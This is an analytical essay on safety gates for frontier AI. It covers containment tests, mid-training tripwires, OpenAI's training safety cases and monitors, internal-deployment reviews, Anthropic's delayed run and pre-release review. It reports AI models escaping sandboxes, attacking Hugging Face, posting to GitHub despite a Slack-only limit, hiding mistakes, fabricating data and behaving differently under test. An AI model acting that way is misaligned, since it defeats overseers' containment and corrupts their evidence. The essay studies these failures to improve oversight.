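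Containment, by contrast, can be tested in advance. A developer can put its existing model in the planned environment and see whether it escapes. OpenAI's safety case in September relied on the false assumption that the model could not reach the internet, and such a trial might have exposed the mistake. Anthropic has built a system that blocks anything resembling an attempt to escape or exploit a test, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Fortune (2026). It also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its clusters by default. A reviewer could check both measures before a training run, but neither is guaranteed to contain a model that is better at finding flaws than the one used in the trial.

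The developer also needs a stopping plan that names the observations that would halt the run, the person who must act on them and the time allowed. It can rehearse this plan too. In September, OpenAI's run did not stop automatically as it was supposed to, a fault that a drill could have found. A good plan partly makes up for weak forecasts, because the developer only has to notice what the model does in time, rather than predict it. The plan helps less with theft, since stopping a run does not bring back stolen weights.

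### Anthropic's delayed run

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. This was a rare example of a company holding back a run that had not started. Amodei said the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. No incident or suspected incident prompted the decision. He also called for laws requiring risk assessments before training.

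Amodei cited two of the five grounds. The delay was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, for security, Anthropic set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is also replacing outside software with its own. For alignment, it is improving its RL environments and pretraining data, and before adopting major new training methods it checks whether they are safe and leave the model open to monitoring. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety work, and more than 100 others are following. The number of security fixes shows how much work was done and how much was wrong, but a reviewer cannot infer from it how many flaws remain.

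Amodei's reasons for the delay concerned the state of Anthropic's own preparations, and did not include a forecast of what the next model would be able to do or a failure of containment. This matters for the objection that there is no model to test before training. An outside reviewer who inspected the clusters in November could have reached the same conclusion about the security of the weights, but would have had less evidence about alignment.

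Anthropic has something like a stopping rule that applies before the training run. It will postpone the start again if the improvements fall short in January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Smaller research projects continue in the meantime. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei did not explain why he thinks safe development is possible, or how he would find out if it were not. The objection is fair, because a promise to stop is worth much more when the company has said what would trigger it.

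Outsiders cannot easily verify the delay either. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and the company alone decides when its preparations are good enough, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its computers for later phases, as it would have done anyway. Anthropic's figures are consistent with this. According to 机器之心, they include unreleased models from August, September and November, and the November model had a sharply lower loss. Another commenter replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause after such a public statement.

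The best evidence that something did change is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public, because a false statement there would carry legal risk. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic told investors in the prospectus that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month. It said the delay was to protect the weights from theft. In November it added alignment as a reason, which is much harder for an outsider to check.

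## How would checks and limits during training work?

Developers can't reliably forecast what a model will be able to do, so they test checkpoints during the training run. Before the run, they decide which abilities would be dangerous and what they will do if one appears. If a checkpoint does too well on the tests, they stop training until better protection is in place. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, called such plans if-then commitments and the ability that triggers the obligation a tripwire. One of his examples is a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. By the end of 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed plans of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would write one.

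### Thresholds, steps and halts

The developer starts with a danger threshold, which describes what the model must not be able to do without stronger safeguards. METR compared the policies of twelve companies and found that most describe such a threshold and check test results against it.

The developer needs a warning threshold below the danger threshold, because the model keeps improving between tests. The warning threshold must be low enough that a model just under it at one test cannot reach the danger threshold before the next. Suppose a model would become dangerous at 100 units of effective compute, and the developer tests after every fourfold increase. A model that passed at 26 units could reach 104 before the next test, so the warning threshold must be 25 or lower. Testers also tend to get less out of a model than determined users do. If that gap is equivalent to a threefold difference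 in effective compute, the warning threshold drops to 100 ÷ (4 × 3), or about 8 units. It would be about 17 if the developer tested after every twofold increase, and under 6 with sixfold increases. Wider steps require fewer tests, but the developer then has to halt at a much weaker model.

Thorough tests are slow and expensive, so a developer can run cheap ones first. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are not yet among the strongest, begins with low-cost evaluations and sets thresholds at three levels: general capability, "pre-hazard" and hazardous. If a model scores below the general capability threshold, the company has little reason to pay biologists to examine it.

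When a checkpoint reaches the warning, the developer stops the run. It keeps its training progress because it has the checkpoint, but its chips may stand idle while staff test more thoroughly and build safeguards. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 gives an idea of how a restart works. OpenAI stopped its frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then opened a more limited route for running code and assessed each workload before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security. Many workloads were still waiting for upgraded environments when Help Net Security published its article. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new environments first, since a halt stops that research too.

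### The steps in the first company policies

The early policies measured the distance between tests in effective compute, so a run with four times the compute of the last one and methods 2.5 times as efficient counts as a tenfold increase. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings (log 10 ÷ log 2).

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, required a test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including in the middle of a training run. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for one after every twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for one after every sixfold increase. The table shows how often each rule would call for a test during a 100-day run that used compute at a steady rate and scaled up tenfold from a model the company had already tested.

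| Policy | Step in effective compute | Steps in a tenfold scale-up | Days on which a test falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Twofold | 3.3 | 20, 40 and 80 |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Fourfold | 1.7 | 40 |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Sixfold | 1.3 | 60 |

Even the twofold rule leaves 40 days between its last two tests, because each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Anthropic added a buffer so that training could continue while the tests ran, aiming to place its warning a factor of six below the level that worried it. Because the tests were a factor of four apart, only a factor of 1.5 was left to cover the time the tests took and anything the testers missed.

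Later versions of these policies mostly moved away from fixed numbers. Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision promised regular evaluation but set no fixed step in effective compute, and neither did OpenAI's April 2025 framework. Anthropic kept its fourfold step in its October 2024 revision, but in February 2026 it rebuilt the policy around published risk reports. These changes gave the companies more flexibility, but they also removed a rule simple enough that outsiders could notice when a company broke it.

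### Why a checkpoint can pass when the finished model would not

There was also a good technical reason to doubt the numbers, because a checkpoint is weaker than its compute suggests. DeepMind's formula for loss gives 1.94 for a finished model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. A run with ten times the compute and the same ratio of parameters to tokens has used as much compute as that model when it is one tenth complete, but its larger network has seen only 0.44 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of about 1.97 at that point and 1.86 at the end, though the comparison is rough because the formula describes finished runs. A developer who compares the early checkpoint with the smaller finished model would therefore underrate the run.

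A checkpoint from pretraining also has little practice at following instructions or using tools. Testers have to train it further before they can see what it might do, and they may do this badly or in a hurry. To address this, Karnofsky proposes pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run. For a weapons tripwire, the model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task that is as difficult as making the weapon. A developer could run the limit eval rarely and use it to judge the tests that are easier to run, which are only useful if a model that fails them would almost certainly fail the limit eval too.

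The rules in the table can also miss capabilities gained through reinforcement learning (RL). Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and the developer then adds 10 units of RL. Total compute has risen by a factor of 1.1, which triggers none of the rules, although the model may have learned to break into software. In theory, effective compute should capture the gain. Anthropic's 2023 policy defined it as roughly the compute a model would have needed without any improvement in pretraining or fine-tuning methods. However, the policy suggested tracking it with the model's loss, and step-by-step reasoning does not lower the loss.

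In their early policies, Anthropic required a test every three months, Google DeepMind required one for every three months of fine-tuning progress, and OpenAI required one after any major algorithmic breakthrough. Three months may be too long, because in 2026 only two months passed between the first known note from one OpenAI agent to others in training and the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI has since turned to continuous checks. Help Net Security reported that small classifiers read a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning they can see. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. Staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a serious problem could run for about an hour, compared with two days in the July attack. The monitoring adds an estimated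 20 per cent to the computing cost of whatever it covers. It applied first to RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. From 7 August it also applied to all tool use by Astra.

These monitors detect what a model does unasked, so they can't replace the tests in the early policies, which measure what a checkpoint can do if someone asks. A model that could help a terrorist but behaves well in training would set off no alarm.

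### OpenAI's guidelines for RL runs

On 28 September, after the July attack and a smaller escape eight days earlier, OpenAI published guidelines that combine the two kinds of check with a review. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. This would put a training gate in the middle of a model's development, after pretraining, when the model starts to act and use tools.

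The documentation covers how training shapes the model's behaviour, how well OpenAI contains the model, and how well monitors watch it. On behaviour, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that agents and human reviewers look for flawed RL environments that reward cheating, and that OpenAI tracks whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The Indian Express adds that OpenAI wants "blocking thresholds" for test awareness. OpenAI also wants to keep a model's step-by-step reasoning hidden from automated graders, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks could learn to hide what it is doing.

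OpenAI would use checkpoints from its own frontier training runs to test its defences as well as to measure danger. The checkpoints would attack the sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models run code, and every service a model can reach. This is a better test than using an older model, but the attacks themselves need containing, and OpenAI would subject them to a safety analysis. It would also store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.

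After the training team writes its case, someone from another team writes a dissent that points out any weaknesses and gives an independent view of the risk, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, such as the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run alone. The leaders in charge of a run also answer for its safety case and for any incident, and OpenAI would count this in their performance reviews. An internal oversight body, such as the board's safety and security committee, can read the documents, and auditors get enough access to check them.

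Giving several reviewers a veto is safer than a majority vote if the main danger is that someone overlooks a problem. It helps less if the reviewers all face the same pressure, and here they all work for the company that pays for any delay. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz proposed giving vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff as well, so that they do not all sit at one level of management. He thought the guidelines would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully carried them out, but would still fall short of a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. That seems right, because otherwise the company would learn nothing from near misses.

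The guidelines have two rules for pausing training runs. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run pauses automatically. If a new finding, such as an unknown security flaw, undermines the safety case, the company must start a plan to pause every related run. The second rule is stronger because many runs can depend on the same false assumption about a network. The first would not have been enough on 20 September, when a reviewer acknowledged the alert but the run continued. Either somebody has to decide quickly after the acknowledgement whether to stop the run, or the software has to stop it whether or not anyone has seen the alert.

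Stopping a training run may not undo its effects. IT之家 reports that OpenAI wants to be able to trace every use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models, so that it can reverse the results.

People disagree about what a safety case for training must prove. Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, complained that OpenAI starts by assuming RL must happen and then tries to minimize incidents. He thinks a company should first guarantee that its training will not interfere with other people's systems, and that any difficulty in doing so is the company's problem. Mowshowitz would tolerate some interference as long as the possible damage is small enough for the company to pay for, and it does pay. He sees potentially unlimited damage as a very different situation. OpenAI would probably have trained very little in the autumn of 2026 under Heelan's standard, given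 how its September safety case failed. A reviewer applying Mowshowitz's standard would need an estimate of the worst case, which developers are poor at making.

OpenAI described the guidelines as early and said it was putting them into effect internally. It said that by 18 November it had introduced safety cases and was running its frontier training without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape, and it reviews all of these measures itself.

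### What became of Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's history shows how a company can change its own halting rule once the rule becomes expensive. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build stronger models got ahead of its ability to meet its own safety rules. Under that pledge, a model that crossed the warning threshold would have to wait until the safeguards were ready, whatever competitors did.

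Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for the change is that if the more careful companies stop alone, the less careful ones will reach dangerous abilities first, and the careful ones will lose influence over how the industry develops. But leads at the frontier tend to be short and hard for outsiders to measure, so a pledge that depends on having one may rarely constrain a company. The pledge is also weakest when competition is closest, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

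Nine months later Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run anyway. This is some evidence that a company can hold back without a binding pledge, especially when its rivals are also pausing. But a company that has promised nothing can restart when it likes without breaking its word. OpenAI has similar discretion. In a September policy paper, it promised to slow or stop developing systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard if going ahead would pose an unacceptable safety risk, but it decides which risks are unacceptable.

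### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, of 30 November, proposed limits that would apply to all frontier developers and gave competition as the reason. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, wrote that the September pause had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, and that the company increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

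Pachocki had proposed the idea eight days earlier, in the essay where he published his company's loss figures. Developers would agree on a level of capability and commit not to exceed it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. Further limits would follow, each with its own condition.

Altman and Brockman turned this into two principles. First, there should be limits on how smart AI systems become relative to people, which can rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Second, developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They think safeguards alone would not be enough, because something vastly beyond human understanding might escape human control even if its makers had aligned it perfectly. They want the test for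 the first threshold to focus on monitorability because, they say, models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. OpenAI defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

These limits apply to general ability, while the thresholds in company policies each concern a particular danger, such as weapons or hacking. A general limit could stop a model with a dangerous skill that nobody had thought to test for, but it would also stop harmless models, including some that might be used mainly in medicine or mathematics.

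OpenAI wants to measure general ability mainly by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. GPT-3.5 had a perplexity of 2.7, meaning that it was, on average, as unsure about the next token as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely ones. Pachocki expects the next new abilities to appear at a perplexity of 2.

Perplexity has some advantages as the measure for a training gate. A developer can forecast it from smaller runs before spending much money, and can measure it at each checkpoint without paying anyone to attack the model. It also reflects better algorithms, which a limit on training compute ignores. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking for himself, called perplexity much better than compute for this reason.

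Perplexity would have failed badly as a limit in recent years, though. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's published figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 came nearly three years later and can do far more. OpenAI made most of that progress after pretraining. GPT-4.5, a larger model, scored about the same as the much later GPT-5.5. A limit set just below GPT-4's figure would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the early reasoning models. Pachocki would also use other measurements, but does not say which ones or how much weight they would have.

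A lower score need not mean more correct answers either. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 45 per cent and a wrong one 55 per cent on each of ten tokens. Its top choice is wrong every time, and its loss is 0.80. A second model gives the right answer 99 per cent on seven of the tokens and 1 per cent on the other three. It is right seven times out of ten, but its loss is 1.39, because confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyses this effect and concludes that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. The effect is probably small when similar models are compared over billions of tokens, but it matters if a regulator has to choose between two close scores.

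Nobody knows the lowest possible score, either, and Pachocki expects each small gain to matter more as models approach that floor. A drop from 0.70 to 0.68 would remove a fifth of the error above the floor if the floor were 0.60, but only a twentieth if it were 0.30. Evenly spaced limits could therefore allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

The most practical objection is that outsiders can't check the figures, as the Greek technology site Infocom reported. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that OpenAI computes them on a held-out snapshot of its internal code. Publishing the snapshot would give away company secrets, and other developers could then train on it, which would make their scores meaningless. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small. He also notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the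 shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Another concern is that the figures do not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens, so even OpenAI's own series may not be fully consistent.

A regulator also cannot directly compare different companies' scores. Microsoft's head of AI raised the same problem, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki accepts the difficulty but believes that researchers can find ways to compare models if companies are open with one another. An independent body could keep a secret collection of text, score every company's base model on it, and divide the result by the number of characters instead of tokens. That would deal with companies' secrecy and the different ways they split text into tokens, but it would not settle what kind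 of text to use. For example, a model trained mostly on code would score badly on novels.

OpenAI has not said where the first limit should lie or when it should apply. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the 22 November proposal did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Infocom reported that the 30 November post partly specified the milestone by choosing monitorability, but left open how the limits would be enforced and what governments would do. Altman and Brockman conceded that interpreting any shared standard will require some judgment, but did not say who would exercise it.

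## Why might use inside the company need its own gate?

A limit on how capable a model may become does not determine how the developer may use a model below that limit. The first users are usually the company's own staff, who may work with a model for months before the public does, and some models never leave the company. Internal use begins when staff move from testing a model to giving it real work, with access to real systems. People who want a gate at that point argue that a model can harm outsiders and influence the development of its successor while it still legally counts as unreleased.

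### What staff use unreleased models for

Most of the reported work is programming and research. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reported that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of Anthropic's code as of June 2026, and that OpenAI had increased the share of its computing power used to write code internally a hundredfold in six months. Both figures come from the companies. Neither measures the quality of the code or how much of the design work staff did, and OpenAI's share could still be small if it started out tiny.

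METR has better evidence about Anthropic, where its researchers worked from 12 August to 29 October. They saw data on training and computing, looked at results from unreleased models and interviewed staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but with a lot of uncertainty.

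Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use the models mainly as assistants. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, staff with access to the strongest internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the staff were right, the company would speed up much less. If AI made half of the work 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go about 1.8 times as fast.

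METR's own figure has problems too. The index behind it may exaggerate real progress because it uses tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take much of the finding on trust. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced in full. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show others how to go faster.

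### How an unreleased model affects people outside

On 20 July OpenAI described how a model trained to work on long tasks had behaved when a limited number of staff used it. Earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying, NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* reported. In one case it was instructed to operate only through Slack and found a way to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The harm was small. As with the July attack, though, a release gate would not have applied. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that internal AI failures can be like a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't on board.

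Staff may also have access to versions the public will never get. Researchers often test "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual safeguards. A dishonest employee, or an intruder with an employee's access, could much more easily use such a model for a cyberattack.

The least visible effect is on the next model. If a model writes the code for experiments, it could alter numbers, hide inconvenient results or steer researchers toward work that leads nowhere. OpenAI's systems have already hidden their mistakes and made up data without being told to, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report published by DT Next. An ordinary error in experiment code could be nearly as hard to notice. If nobody caught the flaw, the developer would build it into the next model before any outside reviewer saw the first one.

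Anthropic's recent schedule shows how late a review at the release gate could come. Between July and October, the company finished training three of the unreleased models in METR's study, known to METR as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. If Model 2 had come up for release in November, its review would have started after both successors had finished training. How much each model contributed to the next is not public.

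Public models also give a misleading picture of the pace of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump at Mythos, an argument that fails once the internal models are included. A legislator who relied on released models would be judging the need for rules on out-of-date evidence.

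### OpenAI's three stages

In its risk post of 18 November, OpenAI treats internal use as a separate stage between research and public access, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The protections also change from stage to stage.

| Stage | Where the model works | What OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments without live internet access | Sandboxing and monitoring, because alignment is less certain |
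| Internal deployment | Employees' practical work, with access to Slack, code and internal systems | Alignment, system-level controls and real-time monitoring |
| External deployment | Work for outside people and organisations, including on their own computers | Alignment and system-level controls, with monitoring in most settings |

A badly aligned model may do little damage if its sandbox holds. But an assistant for employees needs access to be useful, so for internal use the company has to remove some of the barriers and depend more on the model's own behaviour. Evidence about alignment is the weakest kind that developers have, which is a good reason to review it separately at this stage.

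OpenAI monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. According to IT之家, it mainly tries to prevent data leaks, attempts to get round security restrictions, and sensitive information going to unauthorised destinations. For research workloads, OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that can stop further output within 35 seconds of an order. It works from the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each team's own off switch. Someone still has to give the order, but the Control Room would have helped on 20 September, when the automatic stop failed.

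Who signs off is less clear. OpenAI wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its advisory group, under the oversight of the board's safety committee. The group therefore might not review every promotion from research to internal use.

One reason to worry about this arrangement is the pressure to release models on schedule. Months before the July attack, two employees emailed top executives to warn that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. According to DT Next, the response was that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI said that it takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them. The warnings concerned testing, but the same pressure would apply to a manager deciding whether staff can have a stronger assistant this week.

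Anthropic faces a similar problem with its own thresholds. Its scaling policy includes one for "dramatic acceleration" of AI development. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report and thought that Anthropic had probably already crossed it. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis of whether it had. In the meantime, Anthropic was judging whether stricter rules applied to its models, even though it had the most to gain from using them.

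Outsiders are starting to examine internal use directly. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether models deceive their developers, is placing a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that the team will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim is easier to check than a forecast because Apollo can compare it with OpenAI's records of what has already happened, although a clean record could also mean that the monitors missed something.

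Apollo will publish two reports, one on internal deployment. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing anything it learned only from talking to employees, though it can say if OpenAI refuses. Mowshowitz welcomed the project but thought it fell short of Altman's pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

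Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment each time a company begins training or internally deploying a new frontier model, extending Anthropic's long-standing call for assessments of models sold commercially. The government could block training, internal deployment or release through a defined administrative process. Mowshowitz supports the idea, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he asks who would audit the assessments and decide whether they are good enough. He expects a company could satisfy the wording of such a requirement while defeating its purpose.

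### A wait before a model helps to build the next one

Amodei proposes a separate restriction on one kind of internal use, recursive self-improvement, in which AI is used to improve AI. Developers already do this when they use models to filter data and make chip calculations more efficient. In the most extreme form, a model would build its successor, which would build its own successor, without human involvement or understanding. Amodei does not think AI can do this yet, but he expects that it may soon and considers it too dangerous for any company to attempt.

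Amodei proposes a delay before developers can use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. The delay would last 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially, according to the passage reproduced in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’*, quotes Amodei comparing the delay to a "control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Control rods slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor by absorbing neutrons.

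Anthropic has adopted a shorter version. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though safety and security work is exempt. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Amodei calls this and the company's other voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

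The wait gives people time to study a model before it influences its successor. Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities need to grow more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. Fourteen days is enough for a round of tests, but it may not be enough to catch problems that take weeks to develop, as those behind the July attack did.

A fixed wait also slows a faster loop by a larger percentage. Suppose a company takes 180 days to build each new model and does nothing towards the next one during the wait. A 14-day wait makes the cycle 8 per cent longer. If AI cuts the 180 days to 30, the same wait makes the cycle 47 per cent longer, and a 60-day wait triples it. The real effect would be smaller, because staff could keep working during the wait, using the previous model.

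Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has modelled the effect. He assumed that the 60-to-90-day rule began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, which he called generous. In his model, the rule delayed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14 days, if kept up throughout, delayed them by about two and four weeks respectively. The six-week delay to pretraining postponed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued. Lifland thinks that last figure is slightly too low, and all of these estimates are very uncertain. They suggest that delaying the use of a new model can slow progress more than delaying the start of a training run.

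Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one. He also favours an international slowdown and limits on the compute that companies spend on AI research, since he doesn't believe that a year or two is enough to learn how to align superintelligent AI. Someone who expects AI research to hit bottlenecks soon would see less reason for any wait. METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it said it had changed its mind about them several times and was not confident.

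The rule has some gaps. A company could improve its models in small steps, each below whatever counts as "significantly greater". The exemption for safety work is sensible, and Anthropic's models found many of the 18,000 security issues the company has fixed. However, some of the work Anthropic describes as alignment, such as improving its reinforcement learning environments, may also make the next model more capable. And if a developer sold access to the model during the wait, a rival could use it for the research the developer had postponed, unless the rule also applied to customers.

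Anthropic's 14-day waiting period also doesn't restrict other internal work. During that time, staff could still give the new model access to company systems for ordinary tasks, and the model could still post something on a public website. The waiting period therefore can't replace a review before internal use.

Delays hurt the developer first. Amodei called the consequences of holding back internal and commercial launches "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Leading US companies are often only a few months apart, so a company that alone waited 90 days could lose most of its lead. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* cites commercial pressure as the reason Anthropic adopted 14 days rather than the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends. A legal requirement would make competitors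 wait too, at least within one country. It would also delay useful research, including any medical benefits that depend on more capable models.

### Can a company learn whether a model is safe without using it?

The main objection to a gate on internal use is that staff find problems by using the model. Employees give it messy work that goes on for days, while tests follow a script and last hours. If a regulator demanded proof of safety before any employee could use the model, the developer might never be able to gather that proof. The developer might also rely more on artificial tests, which models are getting better at recognising.

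OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of its long-running model revealed new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had missed. The company then built new evaluations based on what it learned. A ban on all staff use would have kept those failures hidden, possibly until customers found them.

But the same case shows that a developer can separate limited access from wide use. OpenAI had started with a restricted group, so it could pause access when the model misbehaved, fix the weaknesses and then resume on a limited scale. If the whole company had depended on the model, stopping would have been much more disruptive, and OpenAI would have had more places to check for damage.

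A workable rule could therefore have two conditions. Before a small group starts using the model, the developer would show that it can contain the model, monitor it and switch it off quickly. Before wide use, the developer would report what the small group found and how it had responded. The second review would rest on evidence from the small group's use. The first would not require anyone to prove that an unfamiliar model is harmless, but it would still need to be strict, since the GitHub posting happened during limited use.

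The boundary between limited and full internal use would be hard to define by headcount. Ten engineers who run thousands of agents with access to the company's code can put more at risk than a thousand employees who ask a chatbot questions. A better test would combine the number of agents, the systems they can reach and whether their work feeds into the next model. Companies already make a similar distinction. Anthropic, for example, recently delayed the "full" internal deployment of a frontier model, according to Reuters.

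## What can a review just before public release establish?

By the time a developer is ready to release a model, training is over and its staff have usually worked with the model for a while. Reviewers can give the finished model dangerous tasks instead of predicting its abilities from smaller models. They can also attack the safeguards that will surround it, and judge the model and safeguards together. A very capable model may be safe enough to release if it refuses harmful requests and filters catch whatever it lets through, while a weaker model may not be if anyone can get around its refusals. A checkpoint from the middle of training has neither the model's final abilities nor its final safeguards.

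In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the US think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues for a compulsory review just before public release. The United States already checks cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and he sees no reason to treat the most powerful AI models differently. An independent evaluator would decide whether a model is safe to release, and a model that failed could not go on sale. Sexton wants these decisions to be time-limited and, where possible, reversible. He would also give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access before everyone else.

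Refusing permission to release a model interferes less with research than refusing permission to train it, because the developer keeps the model, can try to fix it, and can apply again. METR's objection about theft and escapes during testing still applies. Sexton partly accepts that objection, because he wants safety evaluations to run throughout development and after release.

Sexton's main example is Anthropic's Fable 5. Another company found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and alerted officials who had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to the model worldwide. It later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had made the model safe. Sexton reasonably objects to governing by improvisation, but the case also counts somewhat against his proposal. Evaluators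 had already examined the model and the jailbreak still came as a surprise, so a compulsory review might have missed it too.

Sexton would accept either of two reviewers. One is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing body, which can consult classified information fairly easily. But government agencies can take years to act, while developers release new models every few months, and a president could use the power to review models for reasons unrelated to safety. The other is licensed private auditors, who would be further from politics but would depend on fees from the companies they audit.

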